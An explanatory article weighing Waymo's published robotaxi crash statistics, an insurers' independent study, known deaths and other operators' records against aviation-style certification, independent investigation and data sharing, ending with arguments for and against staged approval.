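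Over the past five years, African airlines' jets had 5.37 accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for North Asian airlines' jets. Airlines in both regions fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus types, so type certification cannot explain most of the difference. Maintenance, training, airports and government oversight matter too.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

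| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any reported injury** | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| **Airbag deployed in any vehicle** | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| **Serious injury or death** | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| **Pedestrian injured** | About 93 | 7 | 93% |
| **Cyclist injured** | About 65 | 9 | 86% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in those areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo takes the group's crash data from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Data on its own crashes comes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. A crash counts as serious if the police record an incapacitating injury or a death.

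About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Allowing for chance, the true reduction in injury crashes is probably between 79% and 85%. The range for serious crashes is wider, about 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only about three such crashes. Waymo may also have missed some, since it counts a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report. Both ranges assume that the benchmark for human drivers is accurate.

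### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, used a different method to check the record. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that driverless car companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. To avoid counting trivial scrapes against the automation, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard.

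Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68% reduction, with a likely range of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The study's method is independent, but its mileage and crash descriptions come from Waymo.

The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 in the wider urban area. Adjusting for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the gap between the two benchmarks in both Phoenix and Los Angeles, but not in San Francisco. Most of the remaining gap there probably comes from the extra weight Waymo gives to dense districts. That weighting is reasonable, because a robotaxi downtown faces more hazards than a commuter in a suburb, but it makes Waymo's San Francisco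 result depend heavily on a statistical model.

Teoh and colleagues also found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars drive no better. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82% too. This is a good answer, though it does not show exactly how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

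Waymo may look less safe when compared with professional drivers, who are a fair benchmark for a taxi service. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes disputes the finding, which rests on only three crashes. With so few, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

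Critics also look for citywide effects. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. It calls this a 2.6% increase, but the two counts differ by only 0.4%. Waymo drives a small share of the city's miles, so a flat total is weak evidence against its cars, but critics can fairly cite it against claims that the cars have already made the city safer.

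### Deaths

At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by June 2026:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, according to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. He fell into the next lane, where a car struck him.

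CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The crash happened after the period Waymo's analysis covers.

Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would be about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were in only two, a count that low would occur by chance about 6% of the time at the human crash rate. The record is encouraging, but it falls short of the usual 95% standard, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths.

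### Other operators

Nobody can calculate comparable rates for most other companies, because they do not publish their driverless mileage. The Understanding AI article "Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos" lists the injury crashes that smaller US operators reported between August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Zoox reported five, May Mobility two and Tesla none, and some of these cars had safety drivers. Tesla redacts the descriptions of its crashes.

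The blog DSHR (2026) quotes the journalist Fred Lambert as saying that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the front seat. The fleet is small, and the result depends on how Lambert matched its minor crashes to those of human drivers. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that the whole industry shares Waymo's record.

China's Apollo Go had covered more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the government does not publish crash data. That April, the company's cars stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

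### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose deaths happen at random but at a steady average rate. Over a distance in which one would expect three deaths, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none. A company that drives that far without a death can therefore be 95% confident that its rate is no worse than the benchmark. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked this out in 2016, using the US death rate of the time:

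3.0 deaths ÷ 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles = 275 million miles.

One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over about 8.8 billion miles.

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo might need 20 years without a death to pass such a test. The company was then giving about 50,000 rides a week. In the first half of 2026 it drove about 17 million miles a month, and at that rate it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

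Aviation's strictest limit is far harder to test this way:

3.0 failures ÷ 1 in 1 billion per hour = 3 billion hours.

The entire fleet of a popular airliner type flies 100 million hours over its working life, so testing for just one kind of failure would take the lifetime flying hours of 30 such fleets.

Manufacturers therefore test individual parts and use the results to calculate the failure rate of the whole system. Showing that a channel fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 units on test rigs could complete in about four months. Manufacturers then use a fault tree to combine the failure rates of two such channels, as in the earlier example, and follow design rules to address shared causes of failure that no practical test could rule out.

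This method suits a driverless car's brakes and power supply better than its driving decisions. The car uses software that combines data from all its sensors to decide whether to pull into a gap. Misjudging the gap is not a random part failure, which engineers could guard against by installing a duplicate part.

Software updates weaken the mileage evidence further. If Waymo changed its software every month and counted only the miles driven on the latest version, 17 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles. That limit is 16 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

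Waymo instead combines data from all its software versions, and likens this to research on automatic emergency braking that combines data from several manufacturers. This is a sound way to measure the programme's past effect, but it is less useful for predicting how next month's software will perform, because an update that fixes one problem can introduce another. The earlier miles are evidence about the updated software only to the extent that Waymo can show the update did not make the rest of the car's behaviour worse.

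### What an average leaves out

A driverless car could have an excellent overall safety record and still be hopeless in a rare emergency. Suppose a certain emergency happens once in 10 million miles, and the car hurts someone every time. Over the distance Waymo has driven, that would add 27 injury crashes to the 183, and the reduction would still be about 80%.

Crash statistics also leave out harm that involves no collision. The Verge Today reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such delays rarely appear in the federal data. Suppose driverless cars meet a fire engine on a call once every 100,000 miles and delay it one time in 20. Over 271 million miles, they would cause about 136 delays, none of which would count as a crash.

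Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. In October 2025, one of its cars stopped in a freeway lane after a routing error. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The exclusion keeps the comparison consistent, because police records also leave out untouched human-driven cars, but it omits one of the main dangers of stopping in a bad place.

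Such stops seem to be Waymo's weakest point. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and most of the others also seemed to be another road user's mistake. Where a Waymo car may have contributed, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate even if its fallback is poor.

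### The case for aviation's methods

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former navy fighter pilot who has advised NHTSA, has argued that driverless cars should pass tests, including a vision test, before carrying the public. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a critic who makes a similar argument about medicine, that a drug company cannot skip trial rules by pointing out that cancer patients would die anyway. Europe already requires approval before sale, so Cummings's proposal mainly concerns the United States.

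Supporters also want independent investigations. The NTSB routinely investigates civil aircraft accidents but investigates only a few road crashes, such as the one in which a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the most detailed public reconstruction came from an engineering firm working for Cruise. An independent investigator has less reason to play down a company's mistakes and can also recommend changes to other companies.

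The third aviation practice that roads could adopt is sharing safety data. Christopher Hart, the former NTSB chairman, has cited as a model the programme in which US airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators pool safety information and agree on fixes. With a similar programme, one robotaxi company could learn from another's near miss at a fire scene instead of repeating it.

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month, location and type of operation, and they want NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire crash descriptions. They also want each crash to have one identifiable main record, because they had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents before they could start.

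Philip Koopman objects to relying on averages at all. *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) lists problems such as changing software, weak human baselines and the risk to other drivers from stopped cars. It also warns that good results in today's cities do not prove safety in new ones or at a much larger scale. In a reply to a reader, Koopman predicted that society would compare robotaxis with humans one incident at a time.

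Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, takes nearly the opposite view. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". Adkins is right that one crash cannot show how often crashes happen. But Koopman's approach is closer to aviation's, where investigators look for the cause of an accident no matter how good the airline's average safety record is. A regulator can decide whether a fleet should keep operating based on its average record, while still using individual incidents to determine what the operator must fix.

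### The case against, and the replies

The strongest objection is that delay would lead to more deaths. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) argues that people who overrate their own driving are slowing a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones.

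By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected in 271 million miles. At 17 million miles a month, a year off the road would mean about 41 more serious crashes if average human drivers covered the same miles. The true number would probably be lower, because nobody would need to replace the miles that robotaxis drive empty and some passengers would take a bus.

Supporters of approval can reply that this argument works only for a system whose safety is known. Waymo has evidence of its safety for injury crashes, but a new entrant does not, and letting one expand before it has such evidence could also lead to deaths. The RAND argument also depends on the early cars being safer than human drivers, which an approval process would check.

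Opponents also argue that a car, unlike an aircraft, can usually stop, that road traffic is too varied for a fixed list of tests, and that years of paperwork could favour large companies without making cars any safer. Advance approval does not guarantee safety either, since the FAA approved the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes. Aviation also does not always follow its own rules. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the accident reports required for 2019 to 2023.

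These are good reasons not to copy aircraft certification line by line, but weaker reasons to reject outside investigation and shared data, which don't have to delay any company's launch. The gaps in accident reporting show that governments need to fund investigators properly.

Finally, aviation's limits reflect how much more harm a failure can do in an airliner than in a car. Applying aviation's one-in-a-billion limit to every dangerous mistake in traffic would probably keep all driverless cars off the road, including those that crash less often than human drivers. But Cummings, Hart and Koopman can defend their proposals without that limit. They can also reply that a fleet running the same software is more like an airliner than a single car is, because one software mistake can endanger people in thousands of vehicles.

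Approval in stages would answer much of the objection about delay. If a regulator let a new company start with 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 5 million miles in the first year. At the rates in Waymo's analysis, average human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes over that distance, a system as good as Waymo's would have three or four, and a system three times worse than human drivers would have about 57. A regulator could easily tell these apart within a year, and could stop the worst system much sooner. Five million miles would still include few emergencies, so the company would also have to show in simulation and on a test track that its cars could handle a fire scene, a failed sensor or a person trapped underneath.
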